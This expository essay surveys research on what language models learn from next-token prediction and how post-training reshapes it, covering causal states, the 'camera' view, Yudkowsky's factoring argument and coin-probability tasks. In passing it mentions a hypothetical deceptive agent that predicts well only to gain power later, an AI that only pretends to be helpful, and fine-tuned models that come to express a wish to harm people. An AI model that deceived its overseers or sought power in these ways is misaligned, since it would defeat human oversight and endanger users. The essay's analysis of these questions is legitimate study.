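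The researchers trained their first transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place tokens and flip any of their opponent's tokens that they enclose. A program had picked each move at random from the legal ones, so the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The researchers trained probes to read the board from the activations. They then used the probes to change the activations as if one token had flipped, and checked whether the model predicted the moves legal on the altered board.

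They repeated this with three simpler versions of the game. One had an easier rule for placing tokens, another had no flipping, and the third had both changes. The probes could read the board well in every version, but each simplification made the edits less effective.

In the second environment, two discs move at constant velocity and the model sees only a row of 128 brightness values. The best prediction of the next row averages over all the disc movements that fit the rows so far. Edits based on probes for the discs' exact positions failed, but a method that learned to map positions directly to activations succeeded.

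The researchers wrote both generators, so these data had a true distribution, but good prediction didn't guarantee that the network stored the generator's state in a form they could find and edit. Brodjian and colleagues explain this using causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows, so an ideal predictor only needs to remember which causal state the history belongs to.

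For Laplace's rule, the causal state is the number of heads and tails so far. It doesn't include the coin's shape or even its chance of heads. Causal states depend only on probabilities, so we can define them for a person's beliefs as well as for a real process. A language model that predicts novels perfectly would need to track whatever affects the next words, which might not resemble the state of the author's mind.

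### The camera behind the text

Hubinger and colleagues think it is useful to treat language models as predictors of the world whose input comes through a "camera". The camera is the whole procedure that turns events into training data, including what people post online and how developers collect, filter and tokenize it. On this view, the model infers what the world must be like for the camera to have recorded the text so far, and predicts what the camera will record next.

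On this account, a prompt is an observed text, and what it says may be false. If a prompt reports that a diamond is safe in its vault, the model should predict what follows in worlds where such a report appears, including some where a thief has taken the diamond.

This account works without a true distribution. Hubinger and colleagues write that the possible worlds a prompt selects among are in the model's expectations and beliefs, not in reality. A camera can also be a finite population of text, as in their example of whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022.

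But the training data don't determine how the camera extends beyond them. A camera that stops at the end of 2022 and one that keeps running could have recorded the same training text. If a prompt is dated 2050, it must be an earlier text with a fictional date, such as a piece of science fiction, if the first camera recorded it, but it could be a real page from that year if the second did. The two predictors of dated coin reports posed the same problem, since they agreed on every report before 2027.

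Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of what an OpenAI model had learned about the process that produced its training text by asking it whether newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a story about midterm elections dated to years that have none. The researchers took the results as weak evidence that the model treated text from the future as fiction. To encourage real forecasts, they suggest labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, or training on documents in chronological order.

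They also note that "what is in the training set" has no clear meaning once a model is in use, because there is no training set for users' prompts to belong to. A model that tried to minimize its training loss would have to predict what would come next if the prompt were in the training set. Ngo's question about data a model could encounter raised the same difficulty.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, it could do anything off-distribution. They therefore treat "predictor of the world" as a hypothesis about the model's internal structure. The alternatives they list include a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to gain power later. They hope that tools for examining a network's internals will help distinguish these, since a low loss can't.

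### Two primes and their product

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He is replying to the common argument that models trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. In his example, which is much like Cao and Vempala's, each line of a web page gives the product of two primes and then the primes, so predicting the primes requires factoring the product. He adds that someone who can predict your mistakes needn't be prone to making them.

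Suppose the primes are random and have 100 digits each. After the product appears, a predictor that can factor it has a loss of about 1 bit on the first prime, because either prime could come first. A predictor that can't factor it has a loss of more than 300 bits. Abilities well beyond the writer's can therefore still reduce the loss.

The example depends on which data the model has to predict. If it only has to predict the training corpus, a lookup table can get every line right without factoring anything. If the data include many lines that the model hasn't seen, the model has to factor. These lines could come from a random process or from a large finite population, so the argument doesn't need a true distribution, provided that performance on unseen text matters.

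Yudkowsky's most extreme example is harder to interpret. A person makes up nonsense words, and a very powerful mind that has read the person's social media history assigns a 20% probability to the next one, "mongo". A realist would say the word has a correct probability given everything the mind has read. If that probability is one in a billion, 20% was a bad forecast that happened to turn out well. But if we follow Dawid's principle and judge a predictor only by the words people actually wrote, 20% was an excellent forecast, and 100% would have been better.

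Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that nothing in the objective limits models to human-level ability. But he pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that the loss alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It might reason about the world to predict what people will write, or it might get its answers by predicting how people reason. To find out which, we could ask a model for the outcome of a news story, and separately have it predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

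Christiano also questioned whether the difficulty of perfect prediction matters for real models. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before playing. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But if a trained program wins only a third of its games, as it would by guessing, we can't infer anything about what it has learned from the difficulty of perfect play.

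In another reply, Jan Kulveit argued that human brains, among other things, predict their sensory inputs, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Both people and language models have limited resources, so what they learn depends on where they can improve most easily. He expected a mind with limited resources to spend little effort on predicting random words, which would be as wasteful as trying to predict lottery numbers.

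If a trillion tokens of text included a million lines of primes, learning to factor would lower the average loss across the corpus by about 0.0003 bits per token. A network could almost certainly lower its loss more by slightly improving its grammar or general knowledge. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that imitation puts a ceiling on a model's ability, but it doesn't show how capable a model any particular training run will produce.

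### What a model can do and what it will write

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a good chess program would easily beat a model trained only on games between people, because the model's goal would be to predict human moves. Someone else replied that texts often give the result before the moves, so a sufficiently good predictor might play at a superhuman level if its prompt listed White as the winner.

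Bayes' rule suggests that such a prompt would often help very little. Suppose that in some position, people playing White find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of those games. The rest of the time they play an ordinary move and win half the games. Among the games White won, the brilliant move appears in

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

of cases. A perfect predictor of these games would still play the ordinary move about 98% of the time, even if it had worked out internally that the brilliant one was better.

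Sceptics about pretraining make a similar argument about text in general. They say that better pretraining leads to a better model of the web, not to omniscience. On this view, a model that perfectly matched the distribution of a web crawl would complete "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" as most web pages would, probably by explaining that there is no known cure. If it had somehow discovered a cure, writing it down would be a prediction error. Claiming in the prompt that the year is 2050 wouldn't necessarily help, because most pages that currently make such a claim are fiction.

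Hubinger and colleagues describe a real case. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they changed the heading to say that the text was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model claimed to present a full solution. The second prompt made a confident text more likely, but they couldn't tell whether the result was the model's best attempt. (Developers had already trained this model further on human feedback, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.)

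The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on a true distribution either. The frequencies in the crawl's files don't cover new prompts, so the argument relies on a judgement about which texts people would write after a new prompt. We can make that judgement about a finite population of pages or treat it as a belief about writers.

Yudkowsky and the sceptics reach different limits partly because they idealize the data differently. He takes the target to be the word that actually came next in each text, which makes the lowest possible loss zero, whereas the sceptics take it to be the mix of continuations that would follow a prompt, which always leaves some loss. In the pool of 1,000 coin reports, someone who knew every entry would lose nothing and be a perfect predictor by Yudkowsky's standard, while someone who knew only that 62% say "heads" would lose 958 bits and still be perfect by the sceptics'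 standard.

Yudkowsky and the sceptics are also discussing different things. He is discussing the abilities that prediction can require, while they are discussing what a predictor will write when someone asks it a question. An ideal predictor could factor large numbers whenever predicting a list of primes required it, and still respond to a question about Alzheimer's disease with an ordinary web page.

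The sceptics' limit also depends on the dataset. If the population includes pages from future years that report new discoveries, predicting those pages well would require anticipating the discoveries. The limit applies only to learning by prediction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention networks that learned superhuman chess from rewards, starting from random settings and without seeing any human games.

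### Three answers about one coin

Wagner and Abend's coin example distinguishes three tasks: estimating the distribution of text, estimating the probabilities of events, and giving the best single answer. For the pool of reports about a fair coin, each task has a different ideal probability of "heads".

| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a coin report | 0.62 | How often reports in the pool say "heads" |
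| Give the chance that the coin lands heads | 0.50 | The coin, whatever people report |
| Guess what a report says | 1 | The most common outcome, if only accuracy counts |

A model that has learned the text distribution perfectly is right less often if it samples from its probabilities than if it always gives the most likely answer. It would match about 53% of the reports by sampling, compared with 62% by always saying "heads".

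The wording of a prompt can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often people continue with that word. If the prompt is instead a question about which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend criticize researchers who expected the two probabilities to be equal and blamed models when the probabilities differed.

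They make the same criticism of some research on overconfidence. Suppose a chatbot's best guess at someone's birth date has only a 60% chance of being correct. To be as accurate as possible, the chatbot should give that date every time, so its probability of generating the date should be near 1. That probability describes the choice of an answer, not the chance that the answer is correct. Overconfidence in token probabilities therefore isn't always a training failure, but users who read the probabilities as confidence will still be misled.

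Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state event probabilities in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. A well-informed model could then write "50%" about the coin with near certainty. They concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than estimates from token probabilities.

They define the first task using an ideal distribution that generated the text, but the distinction doesn't depend on such a distribution. We can replace the distribution with three finite records: the reports in the pool, the actual tosses (including tails nobody reported), and the scores of the model's guesses. A single future toss has no frequency, so its probability has to be either a chance or somebody's belief.

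### Training on rewards

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining, a stage called post-training. Developers usually begin with examples of instructions and good responses. This step still minimizes log loss, but as Wagner and Abend point out, the responses come from a collection chosen to be helpful, so their distribution may differ from that of the pretraining text. Developers then typically use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. In a common version, the new model $\pi$ maximizes

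$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $q$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible $\pi$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with $q$ as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Suppose $q$ gives "heads" a probability of 0.62, and developers reward "heads" with 1 and "tails" with 0. The probability of "heads" rises to 0.82 with $\beta = 1$ and to above 0.9999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

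At 0.82, the average log loss on the pool rises from 0.958 to 1.110 bits, so the model is no longer aligned with log loss over the pool to within 0.1 bits. The loss rose because the developers changed the objective, not because training went wrong. For the same reason, an argument about perfect pretraining doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot.

The prior in this formula is a trained model, and anyone with its weights can calculate its probabilities. We therefore don't need to know where the original text came from to ask whether post-training conditions the earlier model on the reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback does this. They worry that training might instead turn the machinery the network uses to predict agents into an agent. They also note that many characters could earn the same reward, such as a helpful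 AI and an AI that only pretends to be helpful.

Experiments support part of the conditioning picture. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies the starting model, the prompts and the reward in small controlled settings, and finds that the starting model's distribution strongly affects the results. It describes post-training as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution, and attributes this to the penalty.

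*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares pretrained models with post-trained versions on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. The post-trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the pretrained ones usually overtook them when both had many attempts. For example, a model that has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt will solve about 72% of tasks within 12 attempts, which is more than a model that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

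This suggests that post-training often concentrates probability on solutions the pretrained model could already find, and makes others less likely. But it doesn't prove that post-training never adds anything. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier research as divided over whether post-training mainly draws out existing abilities or produces new kinds of behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both, including small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why new abilities can be hard to learn. If the reward depends only on the final outcome, improving much on the pretrained model may, in the worst case, take exponentially many reward checks.

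Post-training also changes which data we would average over. In pretraining, every context comes from the corpus, regardless of what the model predicts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the earlier part of each response itself. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls the full text before a token a state and points out that changing the model changes the states it will reach. A model that learns to start every answer with a plan must then predict what follows its own plans, and such plans may have been rare in the corpus. A claim that a model is aligned with its objective must therefore specify which version of the model produced the data.

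### A coin with a preferred side

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretrained models learn to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They use this to explain some surprising results. For example, models trained to write insecure code that users didn't request can start to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On their account, the request makes writing the same code evidence of an obedient character rather than a malicious one.

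This explanation resembles Bayesian updating over characters, which requires a prior in the model but no true distribution of text. But Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the pretrained model.

The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks depending on the result. In one version, heads meant an ordinary probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. They tried 50 versions with different tasks, switching which side led to which task. The post-trained model consistently favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while the pretrained model it was based on typically stayed near 50%.

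The post-trained model's probabilities don't fit any of the three tasks that Wagner and Abend describe. The coin gives no reason to favour one side, and the pretrained model's answers suggest that ordinary text doesn't either. If accuracy were all that mattered, either guess would be equally good, and the guess would have no reason to follow the model's preferences. The model was also continuing the user's message, not the Assistant's reply, so post-training had affected its predictions outside the Assistant character it was meant to refine.

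In other cases, post-trained models still behave much like pretrained ones. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.
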